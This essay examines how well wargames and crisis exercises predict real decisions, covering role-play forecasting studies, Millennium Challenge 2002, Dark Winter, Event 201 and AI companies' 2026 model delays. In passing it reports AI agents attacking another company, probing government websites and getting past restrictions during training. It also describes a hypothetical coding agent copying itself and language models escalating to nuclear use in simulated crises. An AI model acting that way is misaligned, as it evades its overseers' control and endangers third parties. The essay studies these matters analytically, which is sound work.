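| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay is also some evidence against the view, common among the game's players, that a company in a race will never stop.

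It doesn't refute the game's finding, because Astra is not radically transformative as the designers use the term. The early pauses that the facilitators doubted look more realistic after 2026, but the last step remains untested.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the first restrictions. That is close to the month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to sacrifice, although OpenAI had not fully automated its research and might not have released Astra before September even without the restrictions. The rest of its work did not stop for long either. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August, six days before the release, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

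OpenAI had another option that the game's rules don't include. Two days before the release, it classed Astra as having reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its framework. It then released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group access to the full capabilities. A real company can deploy part of a system to some of its customers, which makes caution easier and so more likely, but also makes it harder to tell whether the company has delayed anything.

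Axios describes the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all companies slow down but any company that pauses alone risks falling behind. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause alone. OpenAI did so in August, which suggests that it saw the situation differently. A small change to the earlier example of a team deciding whether to deploy shows how that could happen.

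In that example, the team had a 60% chance of winning if it deployed now and a 48% chance if it waited. The calculation treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival. Suppose instead that a failure of the team's own system is worse than losing by a fraction *c* of the value of a win. If the team deploys now, its system fails 40% of the time, so deploying is worth 0.6 − 0.4*c*. If it waits, its system fails only 12% of the time, because the rival may deploy first and the extra work makes the system safer, so waiting is worth 0.48 − 0.12*c*. Waiting is better if *c* is more than about 0.43, even for a team that cares only about itself.

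By August 2026, AI companies had clear reasons to fear failure. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Planning a stock market listing could have made the companies more cautious, but it also gave them a reason to release impressive models quickly. Players in exercises have no shareholders or victims to face, which may partly explain why they gamble more readily than companies did that summer.

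The two companies responded differently. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic announced the narrower pauses in the table. Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public, so an exercise designer who wrote that difference into the role cards would probably have reversed the companies' responses.

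The later decisions are harder to dismiss as brief. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its limits. Press accounts differ on the reason for the wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India linked it to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got past restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising had to decide whether to stop because something might go wrong.

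The August delay is the better example of preparation affecting a decision. OpenAI slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of that document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. The company had set the threshold before it knew which product would reach it or what the consequences of a delay would be, and the threshold seems to have influenced its decision. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and its staff will have to set the new thresholds knowing which of their own models each one would stop.

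## Do players choose as real leaders would?

The AI companies that paused work in 2026 acted differently from the Intelligence Rising teams that never delayed a final deployment over safety. This difference raises the question of external validity, which is how closely what people do in an exercise matches what real decision-makers would do.

Suppose ten groups play the game about the coding agent that copied itself overnight, and in eight of them the prime minister orders a shutdown. Real prime ministers might order one much less often. The players may be students or analysts who have never held office, and they lose nothing if the order cripples a hospital. The wording of the scenario may make a shutdown look like the obvious choice, or the facilitator's earlier rulings may have removed the alternatives. Any of these problems could also make the figure too low. Running another hundred groups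 in the same way would not correct them.

### Acting out disputes that had already ended

The most direct test is to have people role-play a real conflict whose outcome they don't know, then compare their decision with the real one. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, did this for six disputes. In all, 933 people, mostly university students, acted out the disputes in groups. Another 290 people with no special knowledge read the same descriptions and picked the decision they thought most likely. 21 game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, also made predictions. For each dispute, everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions, so Green could also calculate how often a random guess would be right.

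Each role-player read their own role before the description of the conflict. For a dispute over nurses' pay, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, who all wore badges with their characters' names. They arranged their own meetings, and if the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, they recorded the group's decision or, if they ran out of time, the one they thought the group would have reached.

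| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' demand for government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Philco's proposal for commercial cooperation | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
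| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would win all six only one time in 64. Comparing the methods by conflict is more cautious than counting the 158 role-plays separately, because groups that play the same conflict share any flaws in its description.

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement depends on the drug company case. Without it, they average 28% and the unaided judges 27%. It was also the only case in which the game theorists beat the role-players, and the only one in which the other side was absent, since all the players were members of the company's board. This suggests that role-play helps mainly by making people respond to an opponent, which RAND's Day After sessions do not make them do.

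Green also describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose executives role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The executives ignored the result because the players behaved so differently from how they expected companies to behave. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", as the company learned to its detriment. One success recalled by an interviewee is weak evidence, but it shows how an accurate game can fail to change decisions.

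### What the critics said, and what they could have added

Green's paper appeared with commentaries. In one, *Assessing Game Theory*, Scott Armstrong pointed out that the best method had half the error rate of the worst, and said improvements of that size were rare in forecasting research. Armstrong was not neutral, because he and his colleagues had collected most of the data for four of the six conflicts. Other commentators, including Ido Erev and Paul Goodwin, thought some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the criticisms did not undermine his conclusion.

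To test the critics' point about the choice of conflicts, Green added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred and dropped one of the original six in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004). Across the eight conflicts, the game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgement 32%, and role-players 62%. This is a good answer to the critics, although eight conflicts is still a small sample.

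The result is harder to apply to an AI crisis. Green's players worked from descriptions of real disputes, written by neutral, informed observers. In the nurses' dispute, the union's chief negotiator checked the description and considered it accurate. Nobody can check a description of a crisis that has not occurred, and a mistake about what the AI system can do would mislead every group in the same way.

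Each of Green's lists of options also included the decision that people had made. A game about the future may leave out the decision that people eventually make, as Intelligence Rising left out the restricted release that OpenAI chose for Astra. Most of Green's original conflicts were about money or business, and none was a military crisis, so they provide no direct evidence about whether students can predict what a president would do after an attack.

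Even within Green's sample, accuracy varied widely. In the artists' protest, 10 of the 14 groups reached the wrong decision, though nine of those chose something similar to the right one. Repeating the role-play a thousand times would probably have made the organisers more confident in a wrong answer. In a crisis without precedent, organisers could not know whether their role-play was as accurate as the one of the nurses' dispute or as inaccurate as the one of the artists' protest.

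### Do the players have to be leaders?

Green's results are encouraging for organisers who can't get ministers to attend. Students who had never run a steel company matched the real board's decision in 10 of 17 groups. In eight of the 17 groups, Green gave the role of chairman to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups matched the board's decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles.

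A role can change a person's judgement even when the facts stay the same. Green describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people read identical material about a legal dispute. Participants assigned to represent either the complainant or the defendant gave estimates of a fair judgment that favoured their own side. A student playing an interior minister may therefore start to defend the ministry's interests even without having worked there. But the student will not know which official can delay an order, or which colleague the minister distrusts.

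In the nurses' dispute, ten of the players were experienced managers, union negotiators and mediators. Their two groups had still not agreed after an hour and a half, while the other groups typically finished within an hour. Both experienced groups then correctly predicted the real settlement. Two groups are too few to show that professionals bargain for longer, but if they do, an exercise played by students will make a crisis committee look faster than it would be.

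In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green found no sign that expertise itself made forecasts more accurate, although the experts he asked had expected it to. Experts without a formal method were right about one time in three, no better than game theorists. Those who systematically compared the conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, which was still less accurate than role-play. An organiser who wants to know how a negotiation will end may therefore learn more from several groups of students role-playing it than from a panel of experienced commentators.

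This does not settle whether officials and students make the same choices in a security crisis. Reddie (2024), in lecture slides on wargaming methods, still lists the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" players as an open question. The question matters for Intelligence Rising and RAND's Robot Insurgency because most of their players were not officials.

Low stakes did not ruin Green's forecasts either. His players received at most 25 New Zealand dollars, and none of them could lose a job or go without treatment. But a minister who has barely slept for two days and might be blamed for thousands of deaths is under pressures that no volunteer feels. Fear of blame could make the minister more cautious than a player, or more willing to take drastic action to avoid seeming weak.

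Players also come to an exercise expecting to do something. In a 2026 War on the Rocks article, researchers who run wargames warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A committee in a real crisis can wait for more information and meet again the next morning, whereas players who do nothing for two hours get little out of attending. Organisers could measure this bias by making the alarm false in half of their sessions and recording how often players act on it.

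### Repeating a crisis on purpose

Some researchers now use wargames as experiments, running the same crisis many times, changing one feature, such as the players' background or the weapons available, and comparing the choices. Reddie and colleagues made the case for such games in 2018. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that political scientists can study rare events for which other evidence is hard to get by running new games or using records of old ones. They also credit games with ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which real decisions are made. Players can be made to argue with colleagues and face an opponent's reply, unlike people who are asked in a survey whether they would retaliate.

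The International Crisis Wargame, which Jacquelyn Schneider helped design in 2018, is one of the main examples of a wargame run as an experiment. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) uses it to show how researchers can design a game around a theory and run it repeatedly. Repeated games let researchers compare kinds of player, if enough of each kind take part. But if only officials play one version and only students play another, researchers can't tell whether the players or the version caused a difference.

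Testing whether officials and students choose differently can take many games. If officials would order a shutdown in 70% of games and students in 50%, a researcher would need about 93 games with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By comparison, RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. With eight people per game, 93 games would require more than 700 officials.

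Few organisers come close to this standard. According to the article in War on the Rocks, most of the supposedly analytic wargames its authors had reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for bias or include enough control runs. Even a perfect experiment might show that officials order more shutdowns than students in a particular game, but it could not show that a real cabinet would do what the officials did.

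### The fleet that sank and sailed again

An organiser's rulings can outweigh anything the players do, as the US military demonstrated in Millennium Challenge 2002. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, combining live forces with computer simulation. It was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly through better information and coordination. A blue team of 350 played the US forces of 2007. A red team of 90, led by the retired Marine Corps general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed adversary in the Gulf. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), General Buck Kernan, who headed the command that ran the exercise, promised free play beforehand and said the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

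Blue began with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. The strike sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. Kernan had troops waiting at real bases to carry out a landing, so he told the controllers to refloat the fleet.

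Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a request, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). According to Van Riper, the controllers officially counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and based that figure on the "minimal ships needed" for blue to continue.

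The interference grew from 29 July, when the exercise director began sending operational orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Controllers had red expose its air defences so that blue could destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. They refused to let red use chemical weapons. When blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted the surrender of two of them. They also scripted the red commander's location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper stepped down as red's commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

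Kernan gave the organisers' side in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise to win, when it was mainly an experiment to test ideas. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the landing could not wait for the chemicals from an attack to disperse. He also questioned the sinking. The real ships in the landing had to stay in approved training lanes, and the computer model moved the simulated fleet to match. This put the fleet within sight of the shore, where the Navy said it would never fight. Staff had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model because those systems kept attacking commercial traffic.

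Van Riper's report partly addresses this. The model had wrongly prevented some of blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer therefore reassessed the damage, leaving out all hits from air-launched missiles, and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. But the reassessment did not correct for the fleet's position near the shore, so nobody can say how many ships a real attack would have sunk.

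Both men had a point. Refloating the ships was a sensible way to let the troops train, because they were available for a day and a half. It was misleading only if someone counted blue's later victory as evidence for the concept. Zenko reports that senior officers told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Kernan was more careful at his own briefing, saying only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. The command later conceded in its final report that the controllers had restricted red until "the end state was scripted".

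The exercise was more successful as teaching. The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, said red had "sunk my damn navy" and that everyone had learned from it. He later set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to think like the enemy.

Umpires had overruled unwelcome results before. When Japan lost several carriers in a wargame before the Battle of Midway, the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002). A Lawfare article warns that designers' rulings could steer a game towards a result that a sponsor wants, for example to justify a programme, and recommends controlled experiments as the remedy.

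Outsiders can judge the rulings in Millennium Challenge because a computer model produced one result and the controllers announced another. In most AI exercises, the facilitator's judgement is the only result, so if the facilitator of the AI 2027 game decides that a cyberattack fails, outsiders have nothing to compare that ruling with. Organisers could easily provide a comparison by asking two people outside the room to rule on the same written moves without knowing the facilitator's decision. If the three often disagreed, readers would know not to put much weight on how the game ended.

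### When the players are language models

Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, which would remove the need to find 700 officials. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 nuclear crisis games among three leading models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. It announced its intentions, then chose an action that could be quite different, and it had a record of its opponent's past actions.

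Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out attacks on cities were rare, with a couple by accident and one by choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalation, and its opponents took advantage, but in games with a deadline it launched sudden, massive nuclear attacks. Exercises with people also usually have a known last turn, which real crises seldom have. Researchers should check whether human players, too, become more reckless as the end approaches.

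Panda and Reddie reply that such games provide data about language models, not about leaders. They call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargaming, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from human writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down.

Researchers can measure whether models behave like people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed on the overall approach but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose. A planner who needs to know whether a president would fire on a ship can't rely on such general agreement.

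An article in War on the Rocks offers a different explanation for the escalation. Researchers had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let each side set its own aims. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons against each other only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

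The researchers conclude that the escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, which could explain some of the difference between the studies. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who designs games for people. Teams in Intelligence Rising are told to win, and one such instruction may matter more than all the detail in the scenario.

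More runs would not reveal a bias that every copy of a model shares. The same researchers compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

Panda and Reddie's objection is weakest for the role of the AI itself. In the AI 2027 exercise, a person plays that role. A language model would at least provide evidence about a real AI system. But it would still be playing a role that a designer wrote, and a change of objective was enough to turn Red from a cautious neighbour into a nuclear aggressor. An organiser who uses a model this way should therefore run the game with several objectives and report the results of each.

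## What did Dark Winter and Event 201 warn of, and what followed?

Public health planners ran large exercises long before anyone ran one about a runaway AI, and real events soon tested some of their scenarios. Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States in June 2001. Within four months, the country had suffered the September 11 attacks and received letters containing anthrax. Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic in October 2019, about two months before doctors in China noticed the first cases of COVID-19. Both exercises identified real shortages, but the death toll that made Dark Winter famous came from an assumption that many epidemiologists thought was wrong.

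### Three meetings in a fictional December

John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed putting former senior officials through a simulated biological attack. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University designed and ran the exercise, Dark Winter, with two colleagues from a research company. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The other players included former heads of the CIA and FBI, and five journalists who questioned the president at press conferences, according to the organisers' web page, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security).

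Over two days at Andrews Air Force Base, the players held three National Security Council meetings, set on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. The published script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), contains what the organisers told the players but not what the players decided. Barrett (2006), an anthropologist and critic of the exercise, reports the main decisions in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*.

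In Dark Winter, the first meeting was planned as a discussion of Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border, but the president announced that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. There were 20 confirmed and 30 suspected cases across Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. About 80% of Americans had no immunity, doctors had no treatment, and at least 30% of patients would die. Vaccination could protect someone up to three or four days after exposure, but the attack had taken place on about 1 December, so it was too late to protect the first victims.

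The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players had three options for using them. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers would leave 8.9 million doses after a reserve for the military. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and also sending doses to every state would leave 1.4 million. Oklahoma's governor wanted to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million people in the state within 72 hours. The players chose to vaccinate only contacts and key workers. They also decided to inform the public immediately and sent another aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf.

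By the second meeting, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and 300 people had died. Crowds had mobbed vaccination clinics, and 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals had closed. During the meeting, the players heard that Texas was turning back travellers from Oklahoma who could not prove they were vaccinated. The attorney general learned from a memo that the legal conditions for martial rule were unclear. The players' fictional advisers recommended compulsory isolation of patients, but the players left decisions about isolation and the use of the National Guard to the states.

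By 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them caused by the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and more was at least four weeks away. An Iraqi defector said Iraq was responsible. Intelligence officials considered the claim highly credible but had no forensic evidence, which left the players in much the same position as those in RAND's Robot Insurgency. The last briefing projected that cases would rise tenfold with each round of infection, and that by 6 February there would be 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. The briefers called these figures "highly speculative". The exercise ended there, and Barrett writes that the players came away with a strong impression that they had done little to contain the disease.

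The organisers' decisions contributed to that impression. The players had picked a strategy that used about a million doses. But between the first two meetings, the organisers introduced political pressure that forced the release of another 9 million: a million to each of the first three states and half a million to each of 12 states. With 1.75 million for the military, that left 1.25 million. This is a believable account of how governors would behave, but it means the exercise can't show whether the players' own strategy would have worked.

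### How one number produced a million deaths

The designers assumed that the attackers infected 3,000 people and that each patient infected ten others. Three more rounds of infection give 3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 3 million cases. The calculation multiplies by the assumed rate three times, so halving the rate cuts the result to an eighth.

J. Michael Lane, who used to run the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), thought ten infections per patient was far too high. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. Patients cannot pass on the virus until they have symptoms, and by then they usually feel too ill to leave their beds. Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate them.

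Other researchers chose numbers in between. The CDC-led model in Meltzer, Damon and colleagues' *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001) assumed three infections per patient. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, of a British research centre at Porton Down, estimated that each patient would infect four to six people in the community, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). The table applies different rates to Dark Winter's 3,000 initial infections and keeps the exercise's assumption that about a third of patients die.

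| People infected by each patient | Cases in the fourth generation | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 375,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even the lowest figure would mean a national disaster, but it would require a different response from the highest. The assumed pace of AI progress similarly influences the AI 2027 exercise.

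The designers defended their number with evidence from 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, each of which began when a traveller brought the virus into a country that had eliminated it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says on its page that a European patient could infect 10 to 20 people, and that smallpox has never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. Gani and Leach thought that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks, but that estimates of around two ignored how many people had been immune at the time. They also accepted that a patient might infect 10 to 12 others in the short time before doctors recognised the disease.

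*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), a later and fuller review of the European record, analysed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patient in an outbreak typically infected two people. The median was one in community outbreaks and 12 in hospital outbreaks. When doctors recognised the first case as smallpox, the median was one, compared with five when they did not. The largest outbreak had 134 cases. Health workers eventually controlled all 30 of the outbreaks with detailed records, mainly by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

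This supports Lane, though less strongly than it seems. With thousands of initial cases, the total depends on the average number of infections per patient, not the typical number. Suppose that of ten patients, eight infect one person each, one infects 12 and one infects 30. The typical patient infects one person, but the average is five. The outbreaks in the review were similarly uneven, with first patients infecting from zero to 38 people each. Also, many of the people around them had been vaccinated as children.

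The weakest part of the designers' assumption is that each patient kept infecting ten others. In their scenario, doctors confirmed smallpox on 9 December, when only 50 of the 3,000 victims were known or suspected cases. Most of the others would have developed a rash, and so become infectious, after every hospital in the country had been warned. If the 3,000 victims still infected ten people each, but isolation and vaccination then cut the rate to one new infection for every two patients, the next three generations would have 30,000, 15,000 and 7,500 cases. The total would be about 56,000 cases instead of more than 3 million.

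The best reply is that contact tracing might fail when so many people are ill at once. In the script, each patient has 100 contacts, so health workers would have to find 300,000 people for the first 3,000 cases alone. No outbreak in the review came close to that. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004), published in a series that O'Toole and Inglesby helped edit, made the related argument that policymakers had not adequately considered a competent attack, perhaps with an aerosol or an engineered virus. The historical record can't rule this out, because nobody in it was trying to spread the disease, but it doesn't support a rate of ten for generation after generation.

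### What the exercise changed

The first large order for the American stockpile of smallpox vaccine came before Dark Winter, though people sometimes credit the exercise with the stockpile. The CDC awarded a contract for new vaccine in 2000, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of efforts to control chemical and biological weapons. The exercise's script includes the order, for 40 million doses, with the first deliveries arriving in 2004. Part of the government was therefore already worried about smallpox, and officials had started to fix the shortage that the players struggled with.

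In July 2001, a month after playing the president, Nunn told a congressional committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Few people heard about the exercise at first, and most who did were not very alarmed, according to the University of Pittsburgh's magazine Pitt Med. That changed after September 11. Soon after the attacks, and before the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing.

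Miller reported in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark* that the government then went far beyond its original order and negotiated the purchase of enough vaccine for everyone in the country. The drug company Aventis Pasteur also handed over about 85 million doses it had found in its freezers, where they had been for some 40 years.

The attacks were clearly the main reason for the change in scale, since the exercise had caused little alarm on its own. But they don't fully explain the choice of disease, because anthrax does not spread from person to person and smallpox vaccine does not protect against it. Dark Winter gave frightened officials a vivid story about a contagious weapon, told by a former senator, and this probably helped direct attention to smallpox. The contract from 2000 shows, however, that smallpox would have been a high priority anyway.

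The size of the purchase is also hard to explain by disease models alone. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that an attack with 100 initial cases and three infections per patient would require about 9 million doses if quarantine and vaccination were combined, or about 29 million on a much more cautious estimate. If each patient infected only two people, about 3.3 million doses would be enough. Dark Winter began with 30 times as many cases, so its designers could reasonably have asked for much more. Buying a dose for everybody also helps a president politically by removing the need to choose who gets one. The players had found that choice very difficult, and it would be difficult at almost any rate of infection.

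Using the exercise to support vaccinating people before an attack was more questionable. In late 2002, the government planned to offer vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had mentioned Dark Winter a number of times. Barrett writes that the organisers' briefings to the vice president and the national security adviser won support for a national vaccination campaign. However, his only source is SourceWatch, a volunteer-written website, so this is weak evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind.

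The rate of infection affects whether to vaccinate everyone before an attack, because the vaccine can kill. Lane and his colleagues estimated that vaccinating all Americans would cause at least 125 deaths, according to Science News' *The Vaccinia Dilemma*. If it also prevented every death in an attack as deadly as Dark Winter's, which killed a million people, it would save lives on average when the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 8,000. With the 27,000 deaths that follow from three infections per patient, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 216. A president who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would vaccinate everyone on the first assumption and nobody on the second. Both real thresholds would be higher, because officials could still vaccinate people after an attack began.

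Lane preferred to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders in advance and everyone else only after contact with a patient. The campaign fell so far short that the number of people vaccinated was much closer to Lane's figure than to the government's target. Dark Winter may have helped to start the campaign, but millions of people were still unwilling to accept a small, certain risk as protection against an attack that might never come.

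### An exercise built to persuade

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes the exercise as a way to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack. The exercise did this well. The players had to decide who should get scarce vaccine, whether a governor could close a border and how much to tell the public, all problems that would arise in an epidemic of almost any size.

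But the organisers also used the exercise to argue for more spending on biodefence, and some of their findings repeated what they had told the players. One finding was that American hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity for an emergency. In the first meeting, Inglesby had shown the players a slide listing "no surge capacity" in the health system. The claim may well have been accurate, but evidence for it has to come from hospitals, not from watching former officials react to the slide for two days.

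The vaccine shortage is better supported because the exercise's number was close to the actual stock, which the organisers put at between 7 and 12 million doses. Anyone could have made the same point with a page of figures, which would have been cheaper and easier to check. The exercise made people pay attention to the shortage, but it did so by presenting an accurate number for vaccine alongside a doubtful one for deaths.

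Barrett mainly objects to what the designers left out. They based their assumptions partly on a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia, in which a single traveller led to 174 infections. Kosovo had 5% of the country's people and 71% of the cases. Up to 30% of its population was unvaccinated, and all the major medical laboratories were elsewhere. Yet none of the 37 people who shared a bus with the traveller caught smallpox, nor did any of the 21 members of his household. The government began vaccinating the day after confirming the first case, and the epidemic ended. Barrett argues that the word "bioterrorism" drew attention to the attackers and away from lessons like these, which apply whether or not an outbreak is deliberate.

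The players heard about the shortage of hospital beds but little about outbreaks that health workers had contained quickly. A pessimistic scenario is fair for training, but it is misleading when a defence secretary cites it as a reason to vaccinate millions of people, because the audience doesn't know which examples the designers rejected.

The designers also chose Iraq as the apparent culprit. Their opening briefing described Iraq importing equipment it could use to make biological weapons, and a later memo reported strange activity around an Iraqi laboratory. No biological weapons programme turned up after the 2003 invasion. Barrett thinks that implicating Iraq brought a political agenda into the exercise and risked discrediting its other lessons. The players could have debated the same vaccine policy without a suspect.

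### Atlantic Storm and Clade X

O'Toole and Inglesby's group moved to the University of Pittsburgh and in 2005 helped run Atlantic Storm, in which players acting as heads of government faced smallpox attacks in several countries. Their main problem was whether to share vaccine. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reported that the leaders were surprised by how unequal their stocks were. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the Netherlands each had enough for their whole population, while Italy and Sweden had enough for about 10%. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists requests for vaccine from Turkey and Spain among the bulletins that players received.

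In Dark Winter's script, France and Germany had no vaccine and the world had 60 million doses. By Atlantic Storm, four years later, the world had about 700 million. Wealthy governments had fixed the problem that Dark Winter identified, mostly because of the real attacks of 2001. A different problem remained, since 700 million doses would cover only about a tenth of humanity.

The group later returned to Johns Hopkins and held Clade X in Washington in May 2018. Former officials and a serving member of Congress again played the president's advisers, this time responding to an engineered virus that combined features of two natural ones. The smallpox exercises had been limited to a disease that already had a vaccine. No vaccine existed for the new virus, so the players had to consider how quickly the world could develop one.

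### Event 201 and the first months of COVID-19

The Johns Hopkins center held Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil, and air travellers carried it around the world. The players came from companies, governments and public health bodies, and acted as an emergency board advising on the response. Unlike Dark Winter's players, they spent much of their time on matters that companies control, such as air travel, supply chains and social media.

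Afterwards, the three organisations published recommendations for cooperation between governments and business. The table compares the main ones with the situation in March 2020, when the World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic.

| Recommendation | Situation in March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Plan in advance how to use companies' capabilities | Governments were asking manufacturers at short notice to make ventilators |
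| Build up international stocks of medical supplies | Hospitals in many countries were short of masks, and governments were restricting exports |
| Keep travel and trade going | The United States had barred most foreign travellers coming from China and much of Europe |
| Invest in developing and mass-producing vaccines | The first volunteer had received an experimental vaccine, but the factories to supply the world did not exist |
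| Find better ways to counter false information | Large social media companies had just issued a joint promise to act against it |

The table shows that the organisers chose relevant problems, although much of this required no special foresight because earlier epidemics had already produced shortages and rumours. It doesn't show that governments ignored the exercise, since five months was far too little time to build factories or stockpiles. The vaccine entry is more encouraging than it looks, because researchers took only about two months to get from a genetic sequence to a first injection.

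The advice on travel may have been wrong for some countries. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths that year. Participants in an exercise that includes travel and logistics companies will hear a lot about the cost of closing borders, but they are less likely to hear from a country that could keep the virus out completely. Event 201 did not test any government's pandemic plan, so how governments used their plans is a separate matter.

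### Why people thought the organisers knew

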